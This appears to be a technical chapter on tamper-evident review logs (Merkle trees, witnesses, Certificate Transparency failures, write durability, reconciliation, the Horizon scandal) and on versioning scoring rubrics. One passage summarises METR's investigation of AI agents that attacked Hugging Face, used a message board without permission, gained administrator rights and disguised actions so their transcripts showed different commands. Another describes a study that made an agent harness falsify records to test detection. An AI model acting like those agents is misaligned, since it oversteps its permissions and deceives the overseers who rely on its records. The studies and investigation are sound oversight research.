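Signing keys can also leak. In May 2020 DigiCert, which issues website certificates, deactivated one of its public certificate logs because flaws in Salt, a server management tool, might have exposed the log's signing key. DigiCert (2020) did not believe that anyone had misused the key. Du and Chen (2026) describe *Audita*, a system for attributing blame when cooperating machines cause harm. Its guarantees depend on their explicit assumption that nobody steals signing keys.

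### An eight-entry Merkle tree

A real laboratory would probably keep one log for all its reviews. To show that Ben's "fail" belongs to a chain of a million entries, the laboratory would have to hand over every later entry, including other reviewers' cases. Even if the chain were built from 32-byte digests of the entries, the laboratory would have to hand over about 32 megabytes of digests to show that an early entry belongs to it.

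A Merkle tree makes the proof much smaller by hashing the entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, up to a single hash called the root, which serves as the log head. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it this way. Each entry gives a leaf $L_i = H(0 \,\|\, e_i)$, and each pair of neighbours gives a parent

$$N(x,y) = H(1 \,\|\, x \,\|\, y)$$

The 0 and the 1 at the front prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

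Suppose that somebody has decided whether Chi's "pass" stands, so that the record of answer 17 has an entry 8. For simplicity, let these eight entries be the whole log:

```
                  R8
            /            \
          E                F
        /   \            /   \
      A       B        C       D
     / \     / \      / \     / \
    L1  L2  L3  L4   L5  L6  L7  L8
```

Here $A = N(L_1, L_2)$, $E = N(A, B)$, $R_8 = N(E, F)$, and the others follow the same pattern.

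An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the tree. The inquiry has the root $R_8$ and wants to check Ben's "fail", which is entry 4. The laboratory supplies the entry and three hashes, $L_3$, $A$ and $F$. The inquiry then computes:

1. $L_4 = H(0 \,\|\, e_4)$ from the entry itself
2. $B = N(L_3, L_4)$
3. $E = N(A, B)$
4. $N(E, F)$, which must equal $R_8$

The proof is 96 bytes long and does not reveal the text of the other entries. However, a reader could guess a short, formulaic entry and test the guess against its hash. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry.

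A consistency proof shows that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the hospital also kept the root from 5 March, when the log had six entries. That root was $R_6 = N(E, C)$, where $E$ covers the first four entries and $C$ the last two. To link $R_6$ to $R_8$, the laboratory supplies $C$, $D$ and $E$. The hospital checks that $N(E, C)$ equals $R_6$ and that $N(E, N(C, D))$ equals $R_8$. If both checks pass, the first six entries are the same in both trees. If somebody had altered entry 4 after 5 March, $E$ would have changed, and the laboratory could not supply three hashes that pass both checks unless somebody had broken the hash function.

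Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A million entries fit into a tree with 20 levels above the leaves, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. An inclusion proof for such a log needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash, or 672 bytes in total.

### Two histories, both valid

These proofs connect entries to a log head, so they help only if everyone has the same head. A whole organisation acting together could keep and sign two logs, one with Dov's correction and one without. If it gave the hospital a head from one log and the inquiry a head from the other, both would find every proof valid when they checked.

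An operator can give different log heads to different users, which researchers call equivocation, or a split view. Kao uses "non-equivocation" for the result that one head cannot stand for two histories. That result does not cover an operator who hands out two heads. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the verifier detected no split histories until the researchers published log heads outside the system. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can defeat their audits this way and that users must therefore treat it as a trusted third party. They mention that clients could compare the heads they receive, a technique known as gossip, but leave its design to others.

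If the laboratory shows recipients different versions of the log, they can detect this by comparing heads. Two different heads for the same number of entries, both signed by the laboratory, are evidence against it. Witnesses make such a comparison likely. A witness is an outside party that keeps or countersigns log heads so that the operator cannot rewrite the log's history unnoticed. Before countersigning a new head, a careful witness asks for a consistency proof between that head and the last one it signed.

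Readers can then require a minimum number of countersignatures. If there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $q$ countersignatures on each head, two conflicting heads need $2q$ in total, so at least $2q - n$ witnesses must have signed both, which no honest witness would do. With five witnesses and a requirement of four, the laboratory would have to corrupt at least three witnesses to get both heads accepted, and readers could still accept a head if one witness were offline. If readers required three countersignatures, the laboratory would have to corrupt only one witness.

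Witnesses are more convincing if their interests differ. In Du and Chen's design, the regulator, the insurer, the factory's operator and the companies that supplied the machine and its algorithm each keep a copy of one root, and they are the parties most likely to blame each other after an accident. For the laboratory, the hospital, an insurer and a medical association might serve as witnesses. The laboratory could also anchor the log by publishing its heads where it cannot withdraw them, such as in a newspaper or on a public blockchain.

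The table shows who can get past which mechanism:

| Who tampers, and how | Hash chain alone | Signed heads kept with the log | One head held outside | Several witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careless clerk changes an old entry and leaves the hashes alone | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A database administrator rewrites entries and hashes but has no key | Missed | Edits detected, truncation to an older signed head missed | Detected | Detected |
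| A signing-key holder rewrites the log and signs it again | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The whole organisation shows different histories to different people | Missed | Missed | Detected only if the reader obtains that head | Detected unless too many witnesses collude |

The two right-hand columns cover only entries that were in the log when the outsider received a head. No mechanism in the table reveals that an entry was never written.

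### From time-stamps to Certificate Transparency

In *How to time-stamp a digital document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) asked how anyone could certify the date of a document on a medium that is easy to modify. One of their solutions was to link the hashes of submitted documents in a list. They wanted backdating to be infeasible even if the time-stamping service colluded with the user, which is the most difficult case in the table.

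According to their later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, the security of such a scheme depends on one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values. The second requirement is easy to forget when designing a log. May (1994) quotes the planners of an early time-stamping service, who intended to complete a tree of hashes more than once a minute and make the roots widely available.

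Schneier and Kelsey applied hash chains to computer logs in 1999. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, this method protects entries written before an attacker takes over the machine. No such method can guarantee that entries written after the takeover are true. In 2009 Crosby and Wallach proposed a history tree for tamper-evident logs. Laurie and colleagues say it is essentially the tree used in Certificate Transparency.

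Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for website certificates, which browsers use to verify a website's identity. A certificate authority can issue a certificate to the wrong party by mistake or under attack. The logs do not prevent this, but they let website owners find certificates wrongly issued for their sites. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including the certificate within a set period. Monitors download the entries and check them against the signed log heads.

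A laboratory could adopt signed timestamps for its review log. If the review tool gave Ben a signed receipt for his "fail" on 3 March and the entry later vanished from the log, he would still have the receipt as evidence against the laboratory.

Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, an experimental specification, formally replaced the 2013 version, but logs have not necessarily adopted it. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log* describes two ways logs serve their data, through the 2013 interface and as static files.

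### The failure of Yeti 2022

In 2021 a single wrong bit caused a Certificate Transparency log to fail. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, describes the failure in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). On 30 June, at 01:02 UTC, his monitor raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log operated by DigiCert. The root that the monitor had computed from the log's first 65,569,149 entries differed from the one that Yeti had signed for a log of that size.

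Andrew Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. He flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that changing the last bit of the first byte produced a hash that was in the tree. He reported in a message to the policy mailing list that the first byte should have been 10110111 but was 10110110.

Nobody could repair the log, because that would have required a certificate whose digest was the damaged hash, and finding one is as infeasible for an honest operator as for a forger. The operator could not sign a corrected root either, because it had already published a different one for the same log size. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, announced that Chrome would retire the log from 21 July. He found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault and mentioned faulty hardware and cosmic rays as possible causes of such errors.

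Website visitors noticed nothing, because browsers required each certificate to have receipts from several logs. Our laboratory has only one log, so it should decide in advance what to do if a bit flips. For instance, it could freeze the old log and start a new one whose first entry contains the last good head and a description of the fault. Laurie and colleagues prescribe a similar freeze and restart when a log's hash function becomes unsafe.

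Other Certificate Transparency logs have failed besides Yeti 2022. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal. He attributes six to a design in which the log promises to include an entry before it has done so, six to unsuitable storage, two to cosmic rays and one to a security compromise. He attributes none to an operator deliberately rewriting a log, although four causes remain unknown. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) reports that Yeti 2025, another DigiCert log, also had to be retired after errors it describes as unrecoverable.

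Investigators who find a mismatch in the laboratory's log should therefore not assume that somebody tampered with it, because the check shows only that the log and the head do not match. In the case of Yeti, an expert who had both the entries and the hashes in the tree explained the mismatch.

### Blockchain or witnesses?

Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and combines the tree's root with the previous batch's head to produce a new 32-byte head. It records each head on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and that is very hard to rewrite. Only the head and a pointer to its predecessor go onto the blockchain, so the content of the log stays private.

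The cost of anchoring depends on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charges for 100 transactions on a test network and projected prices from assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum itself ($6.89 per anchor) or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it (less than a quarter of a cent per anchor). By the same assumptions, a laboratory that anchors its log once a day would pay about $2,500 a year on Ethereum or less than $1 a year on the cheaper network, so cost is hardly a decisive objection.

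Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that every option they considered except a blockchain requires the parties to a dispute to agree in advance on whom to trust. They did not test a blockchain against the alternatives, and they accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

A reader must still know which account on the blockchain belongs to the laboratory. The design has each operator announce its account separately, for instance in a signed document. If the laboratory used two accounts and told the hospital about one and the inquiry about the other, it could again show them different histories. With a single account, the earlier of two conflicting heads counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

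A blockchain stores the log heads that people send it, but someone still has to check them. An operator who wants time to rewrite recent entries can delay the next anchor, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that only an outside observer would notice the delay. Witnesses do this checking routinely if they expect a head every evening and verify a consistency proof before signing. But witnesses can lose their records, close down or side with the laboratory, and heads on a blockchain should outlast the witnesses.

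For a laboratory that reviews medical answers, three to five witnesses seem the better first choice, with an occasional blockchain anchor in case a future inquiry does not trust any of the witnesses. How often the laboratory sends out log heads deserves at least as much thought as who receives them. Ben's "fail" and Chi's ruling were only two days apart, so if the laboratory sent out heads once a week, somebody could have rewritten both entries before any outsider had a head that covered them.

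## How can an unaltered log still be incomplete or false?

In entry 3, the review tool recorded that it had shown Ben the full file, which was false when the tool wrote it. Even if the laboratory had sent its log head to five witnesses every evening in March, the entry would have passed every check, because nobody ever changed it.

A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was recorded. It is complete if every event it should cover has an entry. It is true if the events happened as the entries describe them. Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect only integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design, which protects the events that reach the recorder but cannot ensure that all of them do.

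### A valid chain over a false record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, deliberately produced false records to test whether a hash chain would reveal them. They studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents, call tools for them and record what happened. They added a hash chain to the record kept by one harness, aider, and then made aider falsify that record during its runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times.

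Records also lose content without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, requests a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one of the models they tried, although what remained was true. A review tool could lose part of Ben's record in the same way. If he pressed "pass" without giving a reason, and the tool rejected the form without recording it, the log would contain only his later "fail".

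Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked people whether the altered and clean copies had been tampered with. Three people read each copy, and a majority flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. One of the AI models that read the same records flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. The researchers had refined their alterations until a strong model could not tell them from the originals side by side, so cruder alterations may be easier to notice.

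Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no rule for reading a log can make up for missing entries. Applied to the laboratory, the proof compares two possible versions of March. In the first, the laboratory admits two answers, both reviewed by a person. In the second, it also admits a third answer, which nobody has reviewed and the log omits. The two logs are identical, so an auditor with only the log must reach the same verdict on both. The claim "a person reviewed every answer" is true in the first version and false in the second, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

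The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents any. Aider's invented sentences break that assumption, so the proof does not cover all the risks that an auditor of a real log faces.

### Between the decision and the disk

An entry can go missing even when everyone is honest. When Chi presses "pass", the review tool sends an entry to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before writing it to disk. If the tool releases answer 17 to the training data and the power fails before the entry is written, the ruling has taken effect but its entry is lost. After the restart, the log ends with Ben's "fail". The chain is still valid, and no witness has a head that covers the lost entry.

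As Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out, no queue or cryptographic proof removes this interval. A system that confirms a decision before saving the entry cannot also guarantee that the entry will survive a crash. Beshane's prototype records automated policy decisions about requests to an AI system, and its operator can choose among three ways of writing them:

- In buffered mode, the prototype appends the entry and replies without waiting for the disk.
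- With data synchronisation, it replies only after the operating system reports that the entry's content has reached the disk.
- With full synchronisation, it also waits for the file's metadata, such as its size and dates.

In every mode, the caller gets a signed receipt that includes the entry's sequence number and a field stating whether the entry is durable, meaning that it should survive a crash. In buffered mode, this field is "false". If Ben's entry is missing from the log months later and his receipt marks it as not durable, a power failure is an innocent explanation. If the receipt marks it as durable, the laboratory has to look for a broken disk, a restored old copy or a deletion.

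Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro with four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy decision without any entry | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Data synchronisation | 16 milliseconds | 240 |
| Full synchronisation | 16 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk makes the system more than 100 times slower. Adding workers does not help, because the prototype keeps entries in order by numbering and saving them one at a time. Each entry takes about 4 milliseconds, so the median wait grows from 4 milliseconds with one worker to 16 with four and 32 with eight. Throughput stays near 243 entries a second.

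That may be far too slow for software that checks every request to a busy model, but people decide slowly enough that a log of their reviews can wait for the disk. If 500 reviewers each make one decision a minute, they produce 500/60, or about 8.3, entries a second. The prototype handled about 29 times as many in its slow modes. Even if all 500 reviewers submitted a decision at the same instant, the queue would clear in about two seconds.

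These figures need some caution because they come from a single machine and an independent researcher's preprint, and the prototype was checking a simple fixed policy, not serving a review tool. Beshane also reports that the released prototype did not reproduce performance claims in an earlier paper on the system, and gives this as the reason for rebuilding it. The new benchmark is more careful, with a preregistered plan and 20 repetitions of each condition in random order. Even a disk ten times slower would keep up with human review.

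However, "durable" refers only to storage on one machine. Entries with durable receipts can still disappear if that machine's disk breaks or somebody restores an older copy of the whole log. The laboratory therefore needs a second copy of the log elsewhere.

### Blocking, numbering and counting

Since the laboratory can tolerate a delay, it can also hold a decision until it has been recorded. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for limiting what AI agents may do, requires an entry in the append-only store before every action. Here, the data pipeline would accept answer 17 only after receiving a durable receipt for Chi's ruling.

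Such an audit trail is complete only for actions that go through the gate. *Bounded Agents* concludes that it is complete because no action runs without evidence, but an engineer who can copy files straight into the training data needs no receipt. Even with blocking, the log can contain a ruling that never took effect, because the pipeline may crash after the entry is on disk. The admission therefore needs its own entry, as it has in the record of answer 17.

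The timing of entries matters for unfinished cases too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) relays compliance guidance that recommends creating each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it when the workflow ends. If the review tool wrote its entries only when a case was finished, the log would not show a case that Ben opened and abandoned.

Numbering entries without gaps also exposes omissions. If a write fails, Beshane's prototype stops instead of skipping a number, and when it restarts it rejects any log with a missing number. The disadvantage is that nobody can record a decision while the log is down. The prototype also detects repeated requests, so if Ben's connection drops and his browser sends the same decision twice, he gets the original receipt again and the log gains no second entry.

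If entries are numbered only when they are written to the log, the numbering can't show that a decision was never logged. It would be better for the review tool to number each case when it sends it to a reviewer. Then, if case 4,812 still has no decision at the end of the week, someone can ask the reviewer what happened to it.

Cases that never went through the review tool have no number. To find them, the laboratory needs a record that the tool does not write. Suppose another team runs the storage system for the training data, and that system counts 10,000 answers admitted in March. The review log for March contains passes for 9,940 answers, so the laboratory has 60 to explain. Perhaps reviewers passed some in February, or the pipeline stored some twice, or the log lost entries in a crash, or somebody admitted answers that no one had reviewed.

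Sixty is also only the minimum number of unexplained answers. If 15 of the 9,940 passes belong to answers that never entered the training data, then only 9,925 admitted answers have a pass, and 75 need an explanation. The laboratory should therefore match individual answers in both directions. Zhao relates this to the distinction in auditing standards between completeness, meaning that every event has a record, and occurrence, meaning that every recorded event happened. Matching the training data to the log tests completeness, and matching the log to the training data tests occurrence.

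An answer with no matching review entry may still have been reviewed. In one of Zhao's worked examples, an agent's signed log contains three emails, but a mail server outside the agent's control delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao draws no conclusion about the fourth email until another record shows who sent it. Likewise, a missing review entry would prove that no review took place only if the review log were complete, and its completeness is in doubt. Still, the laboratory cannot support a claim that a person reviewed everything it admitted until somebody explains the 60 answers.

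The count must also be independent. If the storage team took its total from the review log, the two figures would always agree.

Good experimental evidence supports comparing two records in this way. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, written outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's own record. They counted anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication. On one set of runs, with all rules fixed before the records existed, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. On another set, with records in five formats, it caught 109 of 115. The tests used AI agents in an environment where messages had to pass through the ledger, so a laboratory where data can enter training by other routes should expect worse results.

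### What was missing after the Hugging Face incident

Often nobody arranges a second record in advance, so investigators have to estimate how much is missing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the records it worked from in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

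OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of individual agent runs and a copy of the main message board that the agents had used without permission, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had also communicated elsewhere, though METR judged that only a small share of the relevant messages were there. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed these and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Most of the transcripts seemed to be missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset, and an unknown share were cut off early.

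METR compared its two kinds of record by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. These estimates are rough, because even if METR had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the activity could plausibly have been missing. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so neither came from an outsider.

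Some of the transcripts were also partly false. METR estimates that in about 7% of them, agents disguised some of their actions so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

METR saw no agent succeed in deleting messages or editing a transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran it. If an outsider had held a digest of the board from an earlier day, METR could have checked whether the older messages had changed.

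### Horizon

False records at the British Post Office helped to convict innocent people. From 2000, its branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. A public inquiry found that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of the faulty software, as Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

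The High Court examined Horizon in a civil case brought by subpostmasters. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes an audit store that recorded what happened in each branch, down to the keys people pressed. Data in the store was meant to be written once and never changed. Fraser, the judge, considered the store the best available evidence of what had happened on Horizon, although he noted gaps and duplicates among its entries.

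This protection did the subpostmasters little good, because the Post Office relied on reports from other systems, rather than the full audit data, when deciding how to handle a discrepancy. In October 2012 a report from one of these systems, Credence, indicated that the subpostmaster in Lepton had reversed a bill payment of £76.09. He paid the Post Office that sum, but denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit data then showed that he had not made it. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request for audit data beyond a yearly allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the charge discouraged requests.

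A write-once store can also contain false entries. Fraser found that, throughout 2000 to 2017, there was a material risk that Horizon itself had caused a given shortfall. Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Horizon's chief architect confirmed in court that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it. If such an entry reached the audit store, the store would preserve it under the wrong person's name.

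A log of what Fujitsu's staff did with their access could have exposed this, but none existed before 2009. Until July 2015 the logs recorded only when these staff logged on and off. Separate change records covered some of the interventions, but staff wrote a fair number of these records after the intervention, and in many cases the person who raised the change was also supposed to monitor it.

As a form of reconciliation, software compared Horizon's transactions with the records of the banks and other companies that the Post Office served. When the two differed, someone still had to decide which was wrong, and the Post Office often corrected the branch's accounts. In many of the years in dispute, it issued more than 100,000 corrections.

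Fraser's judgment did not deal with the criminal convictions, but it helps to explain why courts relied on the records for so long. In a passage that Payne quotes, the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, said the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Subpostmasters had little evidence to challenge this, because they could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and could not investigate the cause of a shortfall without the Post Office's cooperation. Fujitsu, which operated the system, denied until shortly before the 2019 trial that its staff could insert transactions unseen. A subpostmaster who insisted that somebody else must have made an entry was therefore claiming something that Fujitsu said was impossible, and no adequate log existed to settle the matter.

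Dov, who maintains the review tool, may have similar powers over the laboratory's log. If Dov can write entries under Ben's name, someone else should keep a record of everything Dov does with that access. A second record would also have helped with entry 3. If the server that delivers files to reviewers had kept its own list, comparing it with the log on 4 March, the day before Chi overturned Ben's decision, would have shown that Ben had received the preview.

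## How is a scoring rubric versioned?

Ben's entry refers to rubric 2.1, so the inquiry will ask the laboratory for that version. What the inquiry receives depends on how much Ana included in it and whether anyone could edit it after 3 March.

### What belongs to a version

A version of a rubric should contain everything that could change a score, including the criteria, the scale, worked examples and tie-breaking rules. For example, if Ana shows reviewers a passing answer that gives the dose in a footnote, they will accept footnotes, although criterion 4 does not mention them. A tie-breaking rule might say that a reviewer who cannot decide marks the criterion "not met".

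The formula that combines the scores is easier to forget. Under rubric 2.1, an answer passes only if it meets all four criteria. Suppose Ana had kept the wording of the criteria but given them weights of 3, 3, 2 and 2 and set the pass mark at 80%. An answer that failed only criterion 4 would score (3 + 3 + 2)/10, or 80%, so Ben would have had to pass answer 17 even without a dose.

Rubric writers may also get the weights wrong and have to change them later. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with the votes of a five-member panel, simulated by GPT-5.5, on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. Because the panel was simulated, this shows that the rubric writers disagreed with a model, but doesn't prove that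 they made mistakes.

Each version of a rubric should include the training notes, because reviewers apply what their trainer taught them, including any exceptions that were never written into the criteria. The notes can stay in a separate file, as long as the version includes that file.

If a model does the scoring, its prompt and exact version are also part of the rubric version. In small experiments on ratings of conversations, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make a model's scores more consistent across prompts, and that changing the scale affected the scores' reliability. A model name that ends in "-latest", like two in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), is not exact enough, because the provider can reassign it to a newer model.

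Even an exact prompt does not ensure that the model applies the criteria in it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test set with rubrics, and reversed the meaning of the criteria without changing the answers. The scoring model's verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those by LLaMA. A fairly small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain results this poor. A laboratory that gives its automated scorer a new rubric should therefore test whether the scores respond to it.

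### A number and a digest

Since a version has several parts, the laboratory can compute a digest $d_k$ for each part and then one digest for the whole:

$$D = H(d_1 \,\|\, d_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, d_n)$$

$H$ is again the hash function, and the order of the parts is fixed. An investigator who receives the criteria but not the confidential training notes can still check the criteria using the digests of the other parts.

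Reviewers need the version number because digests are hard to remember and don't show which text is newer. The digest is also needed for the inquiry, because people can reuse a number after changing the text. If Ana had reworded criterion 4 on 4 March and left the number at 2.1, Ben and Chi would have read different texts, but both their entries would contain "2.1" and only the digests would reveal the change.

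A label such as "current guidelines" is worse than a reused number. In Ben's entry it would have meant rubric 2.1 on 3 March, but anyone who looked up the current guidelines on 1 June would find rubric 3.0. A link to an editable document has the same fault, since it opens the latest text. Some editing software keeps a history, but a list of several hundred automatic saves doesn't show which one Ana issued to reviewers. The owner may also have deleted the document.

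*GrandJury* (Cho, 2025) describes a protocol for collecting people's votes on model outputs. Each vote includes a time, a pseudonymous identifier for the juror, and an identifier for the rubric the juror used. The rubric identifier is enough to recover the wording the juror used only if nobody can edit the text it refers to.

Greene (2021), in *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, proposes a scorecard for grading companies that sell annotation, the work of labelling data by hand. To earn the best grade on data delivery, a company must supply details that include the version number of the instructions that applied to each item. The scorecard also lists its own version number, 0.3.2, and the time, to the minute, when Greene last saved it.

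### Three edits to Ana's rubric

Greene also grades how companies version their instructions, rating a timestamp or a simple running number with a change log as good and semantic versioning as excellent. Greene rates changing the instructions without the client's agreement as unacceptable, and notes that even one unacceptable practice usually disqualifies a company.

Semantic versioning comes from software, where a version has three numbers and the position of the change shows users how much it may disturb them. A fix that should disturb nobody turns 2.1.0 into 2.1.1, while a change that can break other people's programs turns it into 3.0.0. For a rubric, the disturbance that matters is a different score:

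| Kind of edit | Effect on scores | What follows 2.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | None possible | 2.1.1 |
| Clarification | None expected | 2.2.0 |
| Scoring change | Some scores may differ | 3.0.0 |

The laboratory shortens 2.1.0 to 2.1 and 3.0.0 to 3.0. The examples below apply the rule to three edits that Ana might make to rubric 2.1.

The rubric's editor corrects "recieve" to "receive" in criterion 2. No reviewer could score differently because of this, so the new version is 2.1.1. If a model does the scoring, however, the correction also changes its prompt and might change its scores. The laboratory should therefore treat every edit to a model scorer's prompt as a scoring change until a test shows otherwise.

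She adds a worked example to criterion 4, in which an answer that names a drug but gives no dose fails. Every reviewer already read the criterion this way, so the new version is 2.2.0.

Ana changes criterion 4 from "States the maximum daily dose" to "States the maximum daily dose in the same paragraph as the recommendation". Answer 17 recommends the painkiller in its first paragraph and gives the dose in its last, so it passes under the old text and fails under the new one. This makes the edit a scoring change, and the new version must be 3.0.0, even though Ana calls it a clarification because she always meant the criterion this way.

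This suggests a quick test for any supposed clarification. Before Ana issues it, she and a colleague try to find or invent one answer that would score differently under the two texts. If they find one, the clarification is a scoring change. If they don't, they may have missed one, so the laboratory should still watch the scores. If it later discovers that version 2.2.0 changed some scores, it should add an entry saying so and keep the version number, because reviewers' entries already refer to it.

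The test will rightly reclassify many clarifications. People usually clarify a criterion because reviewers read it in different ways, and once the new text settles the disagreement, some of those reviewers must change how they score. A clarification that changes no score mostly saves time or reassures people.

*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to the labelling of arguments in Chinese court judgments. It allows clarifications during a project only if the existing labels remain comparable. Major rule changes need a clear date and scope, and anyone must be able to trace a label to the version of the guidelines used to assign it. The guidelines are a working draft, numbered 1.1.

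### The changeover on 10 March

Version 3.0, which replaces 2.1 on 10 March, contains the new criterion 4. Its change record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Author | Ana |
| Change | Criterion 4 requires the dose in the same paragraph as the recommendation |
| Reason | "Ben overlooked a dose in the last paragraph of answer 17. A patient might too." |
| Approver | The laboratory's medical lead |
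| Expected effect | About 4% of the answers that pass under 2.1 will fail |
| Recorded | 8 March |
| Effective | 10 March, 09:00 UTC |
| Cases in progress | Finish under 2.1 |

Ana's reason for version 3.0 is partly wrong. On 20 March, Dov discovers that the last paragraph never appeared on Ben's screen, so Ben's "fail" is not evidence that readers overlook a dose there. Version 3.0 may still be an improvement, but anyone who reconsiders it can now see that its main example doesn't support the change. Nobody would have noticed this if Ana had just written "improved clarity".

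The expected effect should be stated as a number where possible, so that the laboratory can check it later. Naming the approver lets the inquiry determine whether that person had the authority to approve the change.

The record includes both the date the laboratory entered the change (the record date) and the date reviewers had to start applying it (the effective date). The interval gives reviewers time to read the new text. The effective date should never be earlier than the record date, because a backdated rubric would turn decisions that were correct when made into errors. The review tool, not the reviewer, should use its clock to select the version. Otherwise, a reviewer working from a printout may apply rubric 2.1 until April without knowing it has been replaced.

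The simplest rule for cases in progress is that each case keeps the rubric version under which it began, through every later correction and appeal. Otherwise, if one reviewer passes an answer on 9 March under version 2.1 and a second reviews it on 11 March under version 3.0, the second can overturn the pass without disagreeing about anything in the answer, and the record will wrongly show a dispute. If the old rubric has a dangerous fault, however, the laboratory should close the open cases and start new reviews under the new version.

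By the same rule, anyone deciding after 20 March whether Chi's "pass" should stand had to apply rubric 2.1, although 3.0 was already in force. The laboratory may also want to know whether answer 17 is still good enough to remain in its training data. That is a separate decision under rubric 3.0, and a "fail" would not mean that Chi was wrong on 5 March.

Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes similar rules for scoring the advice that AI systems give to professionals. Every score is labelled with the version of the policy in force at the time and the version of the scoring categories. A revised set of categories is used only after a new check of the scorer's reliability. When a category splits, each new one is labelled with the older category it came from, so that totals remain comparable.

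In a small trial, Tempest-Walters used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. Two models and a board of specialists had written the plans for an earlier study, and each plan was scored against the medical guideline current at the time of that study, not the newest one. Tempest-Walters saved the full scoring instructions as a fixed, versioned file and recorded the model version from each response. The trial shows that the method can be run, but no institution has yet tested whether it keeps working through years of policy changes.

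### Criteria that change during grading

A serious objection to fixing a rubric before reviewers apply it is that people may not know their criteria until they have graded something.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who had built products with language models. The participants spent up to 40 minutes developing automatic tests for the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, thinking aloud as they worked. The model had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each person or thing in a sentence. Participants used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria, prompted them to mark outputs good or bad, and searched for tests that agreed with their marks.

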